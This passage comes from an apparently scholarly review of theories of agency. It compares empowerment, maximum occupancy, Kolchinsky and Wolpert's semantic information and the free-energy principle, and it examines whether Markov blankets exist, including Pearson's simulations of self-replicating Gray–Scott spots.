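The measures of autonomy and individuality need the fewest assumptions, but they don't measure the work a system does to maintain itself. If a rock is equally likely to be in either of two places and stays where it is, its present position carries 1 bit about its next position, and the environment may carry none. A bacterium also carries information into its future, but it has to keep working to do so. The measures may find where a system begins and ends, but showing that it maintains itself would also require something like Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test.

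### Replacing expected free energy

Empowerment and predictive information can also serve as objectives for an agent that has a model. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) divides the cycle in Friston and colleagues' 2015 version of active inference into three steps: inferring the results of possible actions, scoring those actions, and choosing one.

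Expected free energy appears only in the scoring, and Biehl and colleagues show that other measures can replace it without changing the inference. These include empowerment, predictive information, and the expected gain in knowledge about how the environment works, which drives what they call knowledge-seeking agents. Empowerment needs one adjustment because it measures the options available after the agent has acted. The agent must choose its next few actions according to the empowerment they would lead to, so it has to predict further ahead than those actions. The modeller can also add the preference term from expected free energy to any of these scores.

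Biehl and colleagues also replace the variational approximation in the agent's inference with exact Bayesian updating. The rest of the agent still works, though exact updating is feasible only in very small worlds. So an agent of this design does not have to minimise variational free energy when it perceives or expected free energy when it plans.

Biehl and colleagues also question whether the 2015 scheme minimises a variational free energy at all. In ordinary variational inference, the model stays fixed while the agent adjusts a guess to fit it. In active inference, the model includes a prior over the agent's own future actions that depends on the guess, so adjusting the guess also changes the model it is supposed to fit. They conclude that the quantity being minimised is, strictly speaking, no longer a variational free energy, and they could neither find nor construct a generative model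 for which ordinary variational inference gives the 2015 scheme. De Vries's more recent derivation uses ordinary variational inference, but it specifies what the agent should seek in the priors instead of the score.

This weakens the claim that minimising free energy is the distinctive mark of agency. An agent that uses the same model to maximise empowerment still perceives, considers alternatives and acts, and it would be odd to deny that it is an agent just because it scores plans with a different formula. A proponent of the free-energy principle could reply that the empowerment maximiser also persists behind a boundary, and so minimises free energy under some other generative model. That may well be true, but the same redescription covers candle flames and perhaps thermometers, so it doesn't pick out agents. Minimising expected free energy is a more specific criterion, but it excludes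 some agents, such as the empowerment maximiser.

The result is less useful for defining agency without internal models. Every agent in this framework scores its plans with a generative model, whichever measure it uses. Biehl and colleagues define a motivation as a function of the model's predictions, so an agent needs a model to have a motivation in their sense.

### What the different objectives lead to

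Biehl and colleagues did not publish a comparison of behaviour with this result, but we can work one out for the corridor. Suppose the agent knows the rules, sees which cell it is in and has no preferences among cells.

| Objective | Behaviour in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Indifferent between all plans, as there is no ambiguity and nothing to learn |
| Two-step empowerment | Walks to cell 3 and waits there |
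| Predictive information over many steps | Favours the patrol over random movement or standing still |
| Maximum occupancy | Chooses left, stay and right with equal probability, and over time visits every cell equally often |

In a 2024 paper, Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, a principle they call maximum occupancy. They measure this by the entropy of those paths. An agent following the principle seeks food because starving would end its movement, and otherwise it varies what it does. An empowerment maximiser keeps many options open but need not use them, as a maximum-occupancy agent does. In the paper's simulations of a pole balanced on a moving cart, the maximum-occupancy agent kept the pole up while swinging it through a wide range of angles, whereas agents driven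 by empowerment or expected free energy kept to a narrower range of states.

Chen and Prokopenko compared predictive information, empowerment and free energy in the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. They treated each site on a 50 × 50 grid as an agent. A site points up or down, senses how well it agrees with its four neighbours, and either flips or stays put. The coupling strength determines how strongly sites tend to align. For each strength, they ran 100 simulations of 20 million steps and calculated the measures. For each measure, they wanted to find which strength evolution would favour if that measure were the fitness function.

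Predictive information favoured weak coupling, under which sites keep flipping and their experience stays varied. Under one standard flipping rule, the optimum was close to the critical point, where the grid changes from disorder to order, and under another it was at almost no coupling. Empowerment favoured strong coupling. A site has 1 bit of empowerment unless its neighbours are split two against two, in which case flipping doesn't change what it senses and it has none. Even splits become rare once most sites point the same way. Free energy also favoured strong coupling, because what a single site senses can then be predicted almost perfectly from the state of the whole grid.

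Strongly coupled sites have a full bit of empowerment but almost never flip, which again shows that empowerment measures what an agent could do. The agreement between empowerment and free energy may not extend to other systems. Chen and Prokopenko left out the preference term and any learning of unknown parameters, so only the ambiguity part of expected free energy remained. Their sites also flip according to fixed rules rather than using any of these measures to choose. The study therefore compares which kind of magnet scores best on each measure, and agents that planned with the same measures might behave quite differently.

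### Starting from a model

In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) start with an agent that already has an internal model, which some other information-theoretic accounts try to avoid. The agent observes a stream of signals from its environment and interprets each one with a fixed model, ideally an ε-machine, which is the smallest model that predicts the stream as well as possible. At every moment, one can calculate how random the latest signal seems to the agent and how much it reveals about the stream's structure. These values form time series, and Crutchfield and Jurgens work out the conditions under which their statistics are stable.

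In this account, a signal has meaning because of how it affects the agent's predictions, so an agent with a wrong model can misread its environment. This error is closer to ordinary misunderstanding than the negative value of information is in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, where a correct record leads to harmful behaviour. But the agent takes no actions, a simplification Crutchfield and Jurgens say they will relax in later work. Corcoran and colleagues wouldn't call such a system an agent. For now the theory describes an observer with a memory, and the internal model is an assumption rather than a result.

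In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, Kearney (2026) tries to connect the free-energy principle with integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts together constrain its past and future more than they do separately. The theory calls this quantity Φ. Kearney uses the principle of maximum calibre, which selects the most random distribution over a system's possible histories that is consistent with what one knows about the system. He defines information as the deviation of the system's actual behaviour from that distribution. From this definition he derives the probability distributions that the third version of integrated information theory uses to describe causes and effects. He then relies on a mathematical duality between active inference and constrained maximum-entropy methods, which holds for systems subject to a kind of random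 motion called Langevin dynamics.

Kearney also cites experiments on cultured neurons in which Φ rose and fell with Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far new evidence shifts a belief, with a rank correlation of 0.879. This is consistent with the two quantities having a common mathematical basis, but they could also move together because both change when the neurons learn. The derivations are in a single-author preprint from May 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check them. If they are correct, they will relate two ways of describing how a system departs from randomness. They won't show which systems are agents, because Φ can be above zero in a network of logic gates that has no sensors, takes no actions and has nothing to gain by persisting.

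## Where semantic information and the free-energy principle agree and differ

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory and the free-energy principle have a more direct connection than the one Kearney looks for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's persistence by how low its entropy is, and free-energy theorists describe persistence as keeping surprise low. The two theories overlap because entropy is average surprise, but they have less in common than this can make it seem.

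### Average surprise is entropy

Averaging the surprise −log₂ p(x) over all the states gives the entropy, which is Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability function V with its sign reversed:

average surprise = Σ p(x) [−log₂ p(x)] = H(X) = −V

Suppose a system has four possible states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the average surprise is 1.75 bits and the viability is −1.75 bits. If all four states became equally likely, the average surprise would rise to 2 bits and the viability would fall to −2 bits.

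*Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) applies the same identity to one organism followed over a long time. If the organism visits its states in proportion to their probabilities, its long-term average surprise equals the entropy of its states.

A similar result holds when the surprise comes from a model m that doesn't match the system's actual distribution p:

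−Σ p(x) log₂ m(x) = H(p) + D(p‖m)

The divergence D is never negative, so average surprise under any model is at least as large as the entropy. If the model above assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four states that are in fact equally likely, the average surprise is 2.25 bits and the entropy is 2 bits. Variational free energy is never less than surprise, so a system that keeps its average free energy below some value also keeps its entropy below that value. This supports the claim by Milette-Gagnon, Veissière and colleagues, in *An Active Inference Approach to Semiotics*, that organisms resist decay by minimising free energy.

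The word "low" needs an extra assumption, though. In a steady state the distribution doesn't change, so neither does the average surprise. The surprise at a given moment does fall whenever the system drifts back from an unusual state to a common one. The air in a sealed room also does this, and its steady state has very high entropy. Ramstead and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with living creatures, which keep returning to a small set of states, but their equations for the flow would also hold if that set were enormous.

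### Why the theories are not equivalent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate entropy across an ensemble of systems at a chosen time τ, when the ensemble may be changing quickly. In their five-location model, nearly every agent is dead by the time the ensemble reaches a steady state, so the steady-state version of the free-energy principle would mostly describe dead agents. The path-based version fits the living agent better because it doesn't require a steady state.

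The reverse problem arises for systems that settle into the same steady state wherever they start. Scrambling such a system's initial correlations makes no difference in the long run, so the value of its stored information shrinks to zero as τ grows. Observed information can keep its value, because scrambling it interferes with the dynamics at every step. A free-energy theorist, however, would assign beliefs to the system indefinitely.

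The theories also use different evidence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert need to know what would happen if someone broke a correlation, whereas the boundary in the free-energy principle depends on conditional independence, which describes the correlations as they stand. The Gaussian example from the section on the free-energy principle shows that a system can have accurate beliefs, in the free-energy sense, that do nothing to help it persist. If the blanket and internal states in the first of its two flows are counted as the system, and the external state as its environment, the two share about 0.14 bits of mutual information, and every condition for assigning beliefs to the internal states holds. If someone scrambles that information, the system's entropy one unit of time later is about 0.02 nats lower than it would otherwise have been, so the information has a slightly negative value. This happens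 because the external state tends to push the blanket further in the direction in which it has already strayed, and the scrambling briefly removes this tendency.

Finally, viability covers all the states of the system, while the surprise in variational free energy usually covers only the blanket. The two are related by

H(blanket, internal) = H(blanket) + H(internal | blanket)

If the internal state in the Gaussian example became twice as variable for every state of the blanket, the system's viability would fall by 1 bit, but the average surprise of its blanket wouldn't change. The same discrepancy would be more serious in a cell whose interior was breaking down behind an intact membrane. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by including the internal states in the surprise. It also disappears for a system with no internal noise, because the history of the blanket then determines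 the internal states.

### Inert, active and strange particles

The free-energy principle applies to anything that meets its conditions, so its proponents need further distinctions to separate agents from other things that meet them. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and his co-authors call anything with internal states and a suitable blanket a "particle", whatever its size, and sort particles by three properties.

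Unlike active particles, inert particles have no active states. The inside of an inert particle can behave like a Bayesian filter, but it cannot affect the outside, so an outside observer could not detect this behavior. Friston and his co-authors conclude that claims about minds can only concern active particles, which they say protects the free-energy principle from panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.

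The next property is noise. A dissipative particle is subject to random fluctuations, while a conservative particle is an active particle whose own states have almost none. This is much the same idea as the "precise particles" described earlier. The internal and active states of a conservative particle follow from its sensory history, and Friston and his co-authors prove that the surprise of the path they take equals

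expected cost − expected information gain

where the cost is the surprise of the sensations that follow. This has the form of an expected free energy. A conservative particle's most likely behaviour therefore looks like a search for both preferred sensations and information, even though the proof doesn't involve any planning. Its ambiguity is always at the minimum, because nothing random happens in its sensors. Friston and his co-authors admit that the ambiguity term is redundant here, but keep it in simulations so that simulated agents seek out unambiguous situations.

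The last property is whether actions directly affect the internal states. They may in an ordinary conservative particle, but in a strange particle they affect the internal states only through the senses. A strange particle's own actions are therefore among the hidden causes of its sensations, and the beliefs that an observer assigns to its internal states are about its actions as well as the outside world. Friston and his co-authors attribute apparent agency to strange particles. In their example, an observer sees a fish hunting for food, but the fish believes that it is being carried through the water in a way that happens to deliver food to its mouth. They add that a fish could also learn that it controls its actions.

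The criterion for apparent agency thus rests largely on the absence of one causal link, and many simple devices lack that link too. In an ordinary central-heating system, the heater affects the thermostat only by warming the air around its sensor. If we ignore the noise and assume that the required beliefs can be assigned, the thermostat and heater together form a strange particle. Adding a wire that signalled directly to the thermostat whether the heater was on would make them an ordinary particle, unless the modeller counted the wire as another sensor. It would be odd if agency depended on whether such a wire was present.

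Friston and his co-authors accept that a thermostat shows sentient behaviour in their technical sense, though so weakly that it may be trivial. They say molecules, mice and people differ in degree, and experiments might show where each falls on the range. One difference is how far ahead a particle's beliefs reach, from the near-reflexes of a swimming bacterium to the curiosity of an animal that plans. They deliberately leave open the timescale over which expected free energy applies, which allows for this range.

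### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

| | Semantic information | Free-energy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Almost none, because rocks in other fields last just as long | Applies if the rock meets the conditions; inert or active depending on how one divides its surface |
| Hurricane | Almost none, because any similar stretch of warm ocean will do | May apply for a short period if someone can identify a blanket |
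| Food-caching bird | A high value, because a bird in the wrong forest can't find its food | Applies if the bird meets the conditions; strange if its actions reach its internal states only through its senses |

Scrambling distinguishes the bird from the other two without reference to how the bird works inside. It tests only for dependence on information. A hurricane needs warm water as much as a bird needs food, but every hurricane in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's ensemble has warm water beneath it. Scrambling can only give a hurricane surroundings that some other hurricane already had, so it never puts one over dry land. But it can break the match between a bird's memory and one particular forest, which the bird depends on.

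The rock and the hurricane are harder to exclude under the free-energy principle. Friston and his co-authors suggest that all large objects may be conservative, because random fluctuations average out in them. If part of a rock's surface counts as active, the rock would then be a conservative particle, and the proof about cost and information gain would apply to it. One could still deny that the rock is strange, but only with a detailed argument about which layers of stone affect which others.

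*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) argues that persistence is too permissive a test of agency for a related reason. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but the norms that govern them have different origins. The user sets a thermostat's target, whereas a cell's norms come from the organisation that keeps it alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test separates these two cases quite well. A thermostat would last just as long in a different house, so its information about the room temperature isn't semantic information for the thermostat, though it may well matter to the people in the house.

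The bird raises a difficulty for the free-energy account. The path-based version requires the rules that govern the flow to stay the same over the period of interest. A bird's memory of its hiding places changes over weeks as it stores and eats food. A modeller could include the memory among the internal states, or treat it as a slowly changing parameter of the flow, in which case the bird would be learning as well as inferring. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* sets such parameters aside and lists the relation between inference and learning among its open questions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't need this distinction because they scramble the memory whatever its role in the dynamics.

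### What makes a state meaningful

Both theories assign a probability distribution over the environment to each internal state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call theirs the semantic content of the state, and free-energy theorists call theirs a belief. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discard all distinctions that make no difference to survival, whereas the free-energy derivation keeps them. For an agent with target 3 in the five-location model, a belief based on the full correlation would place the food at 3 with certainty, while the semantic content gives locations 2, 3 and 4 equal probability.

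Ramstead and colleagues ask whether free-energy beliefs are representations in the brain. They list several requirements for a good theory of representation, including that it must allow representations to be wrong and must define content without presupposing it. They also report the philosopher William Ramsey's objection that responding selectively to something isn't enough to represent it. For example, skin darkens in the sun, but few people would call a tan a representation of the sun.

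Ramstead and colleagues start from a deflationary view, on which a neural state's real content is the mathematical function it helps to carry out, and any description of what the state is "about" is a useful gloss that scientists add. They argue that the free-energy principle supports more than this, because internal states are systematically related to probability distributions over external states. They call their position an organism-centred form of fictionalism, the view that representations are useful fictions, and claim that it still explains how living things can have states that are about the world.

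Requiring a systematic relation between a state and its cause doesn't rule out the tan as a representation. If one can work out someone's average exposure to the sun from the average darkness of their skin, the darkness is related to the sun in much the same way as a brain state is to its cause. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, the tan would carry semantic information if it protects its owner, because shuffling people between sunny and cloudy climates would then leave some pale people badly burned. Ramsey can still be right that the tan isn't a representation, so a state can matter to an organism's survival without being part of a model of anything.

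Free-energy theorists can bring survival into their account through the contents of the model. Milette-Gagnon and colleagues say that a creature's generative model reflects its needs and concerns rather than mapping the world objectively. A field of grass is ground to cross for a hunting fox and a source of food for a bird that eats worms. Being underwater is surprising for a human but normal for a fish. On this view, meaning depends both on what a creature infers and on what kind of creature it is, which brings the account closer to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's. But the account still has to explain where the needs come from, because a steady state describes only what the creature usually does.

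Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, make this their central question. They take meaning to be relevance to an agent's own needs, and they treat it as uncontroversial that correlation isn't enough for meaning. They argue that an internal model doesn't supply relevance either, because anything an agent knows might bear on what it should do next, and searching all of it would take too long. In their view, an organism avoids this search because its needs already structure what it perceives.

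They accept that one can describe a swinging pendulum or a Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed, as inferring the hidden states of its surroundings, and they call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions that minimise expected free energy and so changes its relation to its environment. Their example is a simulation by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues in which an agent learns to swim towards nutrients as a bacterium does.

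This distinction works only if selecting actions means more than behaving as if one selected them. According to the proof about conservative particles, any active particle without noise follows a path that has the form of a minimum of expected free energy, and a smoothly running governor might well be such a particle. The simulated bacterium is different because its programmers gave it a procedure for evaluating actions. For a natural system, one would have to look inside it for such a procedure, and Friston and his co-authors doubt that this can settle the matter. They cite a theorem that, for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal. They say nobody can know whether those beliefs correctly describe what happens inside the particle, because its internal states are private. They acknowledge that much of neuroscience consists of attempts to get past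 this barrier with brain scans and electrodes.

### Organisms that change what they need

Kiverstein and colleagues turn to the enactive approach to explain where needs come from. This school of cognitive science explains mind through the way organisms produce and maintain themselves. In the enactive sense, an organism is autonomous if it consists of processes that enable one another and would break down without each other. A cell's membrane, for example, keeps in the enzymes that help build it. The organism is also adaptive if it detects when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and acts to move away from them. Things can then go well or badly for the organism itself, regardless of what an observer thinks.

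Some enactivists think the free-energy principle can't describe such a system. Kiverstein and colleagues report the argument of Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer, who published a critique in 2022. Organisms change in ways that nobody could have predicted from their earlier states. The critics' examples include embryonic growth, metamorphosis, symbiosis, new skills and tool use. What an organism does next depends on this history, but a system that returns to its steady state keeps no trace of how it got there. If a caterpillar had a steady state, it would make leaves normal and flight extremely surprising, so it would be a poor guide to the butterfly's needs.

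Citing a 2025 work by the philosopher Kathryn Nave, López-Díaz and Gershenson also argue that free-energy descriptions may be useful but can't by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. Candles and power grids may have probabilistic steady states too. A theory needs to explain when a system regenerates the organisation on which its own existence depends.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's main viability function accommodates metamorphosis better than a steady state does, because it doesn't specify which states are viable. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly by time τ can keep its low entropy. The same feature let a person turn into a rhinoceros without loss, but here it is an advantage. Under the alternative function, the probability of remaining in a fixed viability set, the butterfly would count as dead if the set contained only caterpillars.

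Negative entropy has a different problem with change, because it falls as organisms find more ways to live. Suppose each bird in a population learns one of 1,024 songs, all equally common and equally useful. The population has 10 bits more entropy than one in which every bird sings the same song, so its viability is 10 bits lower, although no bird is worse off.

The theory also leaves out self-production. A robot that has to remember where its charger is could have a lot of semantic information, even if a factory made all its parts and a flat battery wouldn't damage them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would accept this, since they allow that robots can be agents. An enactivist might not, though Kiverstein and colleagues describe a compromise in which a robot's habits, rather than its body, form the network of processes that sustain one another.

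Free-energy theorists can answer the objection that their theory requires a steady state, because the path-based version doesn't assume one. A modeller could describe the caterpillar and the butterfly for an hour each, but the change from one to the other would alter the flow, which has to stay nearly fixed. Friston and his co-authors ask whether self-production could be a slow process of building Markov blankets, and leave the question open.

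Kiverstein and colleagues reply that adaptive systems tend to be metastable. Such a system keeps revisiting its preferred states on average without settling into one, and they argue that this leaves room for learning that depends on history. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models. Even if someone does, wandering among a fixed set of preferred states would not satisfy the critics, who are asking for new states and new preferences.

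Another objection comes from Aguilera and colleagues, who argued that the principle's mathematics applies only where a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically. Enactivists hold that an agent regulates its relation with its surroundings more than the surroundings do. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* offers a way to break the symmetry, since a conservative particle in noisy surroundings looks purposeful and the surroundings don't. This would stop us from saying that a pond has goals concerning its bacteria. However, the asymmetry then comes from a difference in noise, and a boulder in a gusty field might also be less noisy than its surroundings.

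Some free-energy theorists deny that there is a conflict. *A tale of two densities: active inference is enactive inference* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) attributes much of the disagreement to confusing active inference with other Bayesian theories of the brain. Kiverstein and colleagues propose a division of labour in which enactivists explain where meaning comes from and free-energy theorists provide the mathematics. This position seems more defensible, but it requires accepting that the mathematics doesn't generate an organism's norms.

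A defender of semantic information could reply similarly, by choosing a new boundary and viability function for each stage of life. This would give a series of measurements without explaining why the norms changed. A viability function derived from the system's own dynamics might change along with them, if anyone can find a general way to derive it.

How much this matters for agency depends on whether agents must be able to change their norms. López-Díaz and Gershenson think they don't have to. They use "open-endedness" for an organism's ability to rebuild the norms that define its future viability, and treat it as a stronger condition than agency. For agency, they require an organism to regulate its relation to its environment in anticipation of possible futures. A bacterium whose needs never change could meet that condition, so a fixed viability function doesn't rule out measuring its agency.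 But Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition doesn't require anticipation, and adding that requirement comes much closer to requiring an internal model.

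## Whether the boundary that the free-energy principle needs exists

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test gives a result for any division of the world into a system and an environment, whether the system is a bacterium, half of one, or a bacterium and a drop of pond water. The free-energy principle, however, can assign beliefs to internal states only if the boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that inside and outside are statistically independent given the state of the boundary.

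Friston argued in 2013 that Markov blankets should be common. In a passage that Pearson quotes, he reasoned that if systems influence each other only through short-range forces, the states of remote systems must be conditionally independent. Critics deny that this follows.

### Why a barrier may not screen

Suppose that one number describes the inside of a cell, another its membrane and a third the water outside. Each drifts back towards zero at a rate of 1, with independent noise of unit strength. The membrane acts on the inside and on the outside with a strength of 1/2, and neither acts on the membrane. Inside and outside then have a correlation of 0.11, all of it due to the membrane. If we compare only moments when the membrane is in the same state, the correlation is still 0.06, because the inside and the outside both reflect the membrane's earlier states, which can be only partly inferred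 from its present one.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* shows that this is the normal situation in linear systems with weak coupling. The paper calculates the entry in the precision matrix that links inside and outside, which has to be zero for a blanket to exist. If the couplings are so weak that one can ignore the product of any two of them, the entry is zero. At the next level of accuracy, every boundary state that acts on both sides contributes a term:

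entry ≈ −¼ Σ (effect of boundary state on outside × effect of boundary state on inside)

In the membrane example this gives −1/16. With several boundary states, the terms could cancel only for particular combinations of coupling strengths. They also vanish if influence runs around a loop in one direction, or if the boundary has two layers, so that no single boundary state touches both sides. With stronger coupling, even these arrangements generally fail.

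Symmetric influences are an exception. If the inside and the outside in the example also act back on the membrane with a strength of 1/2, the entry is exactly zero. Influences balance in this way at thermodynamic equilibrium, but organisms are far from equilibrium. The paper argues that asymmetric exchange may be crucial to organisms because it helps create the difference between inside and outside and regulate the flow of matter and energy.

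Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, looked for blankets in two nonlinear systems. The first is a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour, that influence each other through one variable each. An earlier paper had found a blanket there by replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian one, but it never claimed that the true system had a blanket. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories and found that inside and outside still shared information when they held the boundary fixed.

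Their second system was a network of six magnetic spins, small enough for an exact calculation. The network settled into equilibrium and had a perfect blanket when its couplings were identical, but it had no perfect blanket when they were random and asymmetric. The inside and outside then tended to share more information despite the boundary in networks further from equilibrium. This is awkward for a theory of living things, which are far from equilibrium. But both systems have only six variables, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave differently.

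### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to identify which variables in a statistical network matter for predicting a given variable. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn, the Markov blanket of the rain consists of the wet lawn and the sprinkler, which are not a boundary of the rain in the ordinary sense.

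The sprinkler belongs to the blanket because it helps you predict rain once you know the lawn is wet. If it rains half the time, and the sprinkler independently runs half the time, knowing about one doesn't help you predict the other. But if you find the lawn wet, the probability of rain is 2/3, and it rises to 1 if you then learn that the sprinkler was off. Given a wet lawn, rain and sprinkler share 0.25 bits of information. Statisticians call the state of the lawn a collider, a common effect of two causes. Holding a collider fixed can make independent causes dependent, so a boundary that was a collider could make its two sides dependent instead of screening them off from each other.

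Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga and colleagues argue in *The emperor's new Markov blankets* (2022) that the free-energy literature conflates two kinds of blanket. As Pearson summarises their argument, one is Pearl's, which a researcher reads off a joint probability distribution, and the other also restricts which states influence which. In the Gaussian example from the section on the free-energy principle, two systems had the same statistical blanket, but in one of them inside and outside acted on each other directly. The membrane example shows the reverse, a barrier to influence that isn't a statistical blanket. A statistical blanket depends on which variables the modeller included, so finding one in a model doesn't show that the cell has a corresponding boundary.

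Vicente Raja and colleagues make a different objection in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). According to Pearson, they argue that imposing a blanket after the fact lets a researcher redescribe any dynamics as inference, which makes the principle's claims hard to falsify. This objection is strongest when nobody says in advance which states form the boundary, because a researcher who does so can test whether those states screen inside from outside and could find that they don't.

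### The argument from size

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to the work on linear systems. They accepted that a lack of direct influence between inside and outside doesn't guarantee a blanket, and derived the exact condition under which it does when the steady state is Gaussian. In a linear system where the inside doesn't act directly on the outside, the condition is

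Σ Q(outside, i) × H(i, inside) = 0

Q is the strength of the circulating flow between two variables, H is their entry in the precision matrix, and the sum runs over every variable i except the outside one. Heins and Da Costa expect the condition to hold in many large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, because nearly every product is then zero. They leave checking whether realistic models are like this to future work. Heins also co-wrote the paper on Lorenz systems and spins, so the disagreement is less about the mathematics than about which systems are typical in nature.

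Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, tried to prove that approximate blankets are almost inevitable in large systems. For a weak blanket, the sum above only has to be small compared with the largest value it could take. If the products are independent and average zero, the probability that the sum exceeds a fraction ε of that maximum, for any pair of inside and outside variables, is below

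2km e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

where n is the number of variables, k of them outside and m inside. With ε at 0.1 and 4,000 variables on each side of a system of 10,001, the limit is less than one in 100 trillion. With 400 on each side of a system of 1,001, it is greater than 1 and so tells us nothing. A living cell has far more than 10,001 variables.

The proof has a weakness, however, because dividing the sum by its largest possible value turns it into something like an average. When thousands of random products partly cancel, their average shrinks as the system grows, but their sum tends to increase. In the larger system above, an average of 1% of the maximum would easily count as a weak blanket, although the sum would be 100 times the largest single product. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that his result is relative to the size of the system.

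Local interactions avoid this problem for most pairs of variables, since most of the products are then exactly zero. But a random pair of variables from inside and outside a cell will usually be far apart. The pairs most likely to violate the condition lie just on either side of the membrane, so a result about typical pairs is weak evidence about them.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that Markov blankets may be rare in systems with few dimensions but that "essentially all physical systems" have them. If this is true, blankets are common enough for the free-energy principle to apply, but having one doesn't distinguish a bacterium from a rock.

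### Blankets that move

A swimming bacterium raises another problem, because the blanket has to move with it. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat. In a model whose variables are the conditions at every point in a pond at every moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. But where the bacterium goes depends on what it senses, so no fixed set always contains the whole bacterium and nothing else.

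Commenters on the post suggested using variables that travel with the agent, such as the temperature of its skin, wherever the skin is. The post's author agreed that this avoids the argument, which had assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model of the physical world. But if the variables no longer correspond to places in a causal model, it is harder to tell which of them carry inputs and which carry outputs.

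Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find moving Markov blankets automatically. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. It favours the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. In simulations, it correctly labelled the parts of Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a cell. The fuse is a good test because the material that forms the flame's boundary keeps changing.

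Beck and Ramstead support the free-energy principle but concede a good deal to its critics. They say that systems in which all influence passes through a boundary don't generally have blankets in their steady-state distributions. They rely instead on the path-based version, in which the whole history of the boundary screens off the inside from the outside. Even then, they say, finding a blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system in two, "and nothing else".

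Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary over time, regardless of what is inside. The first section described two agents that kept the same counter and moved identically, although only one simulated its trips before choosing. In the small world where they behaved alike, they would be objects of the same type. So even a complete description of an object's boundary can't show whether what is inside plans with an internal model.

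### Pearson's self-replicating spots

The dispute so far has been mostly about equations and very small systems. In October 2026, Pearson reported a test on structures that look more like organisms, simulated with the Gray–Scott model. The model describes two chemicals that spread across a surface: a constantly supplied substrate, and an activator that turns substrate into more activator and gradually decays. Under some conditions, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. The chemicals interact only through local reactions and diffusion, so by Friston's argument about short-range forces, the spots should have blankets.

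Pearson treated each spot as an organism. He took the average concentration of activator in its core as the internal state, and the average in a ring just beyond its edge as the external state. He used the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the edge, as the blanket. The data came from 96,315 observations of organisms in 500 snapshots of one long run, and about 1.4 million more from three ensembles totaling 2,500 runs.

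Pearson also examined two conditions that are supposed to make a blanket possible. The organisms moved only about 3% of their radius in the time the chemistry takes to settle, so their boundaries were fairly stable. But the flux changed more slowly than the inside and not more slowly than the outside, so the strict version of this first condition remained unresolved. In every case, substrate flowed in and activator flowed out, as sensory and active channels might be expected to behave. Pearson gives this little weight because he had identified the organisms by their high activator and low substrate, and diffusion down those gradients would produce the same flows almost automatically.

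The main test was whether the flux screened the inside from the outside. In the long run, the correlation between the two was −0.240, and it weakened to −0.190 when Pearson removed what the flux could predict. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so the flux accounted for about 38% of it, whereas a true blanket would have accounted for all of it. The figures for the ensembles were 38% to 40%.

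Correlation measures only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information between inside and outside, which was 0.075 nats. When he held the flux fixed, it rose 73% to 0.130 nats, and it rose in each of 20 subsamples of 8,000 organisms. When he instead held fixed the concentrations of the two chemicals at the edge, it fell 19% to 0.061 nats.

Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider, like the wet lawn. Diffusive flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If a flux of 3 means the inside is 3 units higher than the outside, then someone who knows the flux and finds 10 units inside can infer 7 outside, even if the two concentrations are otherwise unrelated. The concentration at the edge is a state of the chemical field rather than a difference between the two sides, so it screens the two sides from each other slightly, but far too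 little to form a blanket.

Pearson found that none of crowding, age, size or fluctuations across a whole snapshot explained the dependence. When he outlined the spots by a second method and included those that touched each other, the correlation given the flux was only −0.068, about a third of its earlier size. But as before, holding the flux fixed increased the shared information, this time from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The finding that the flux fails to screen therefore seems solid, although the strength of the linear relationship depends on how one outlines the spots.

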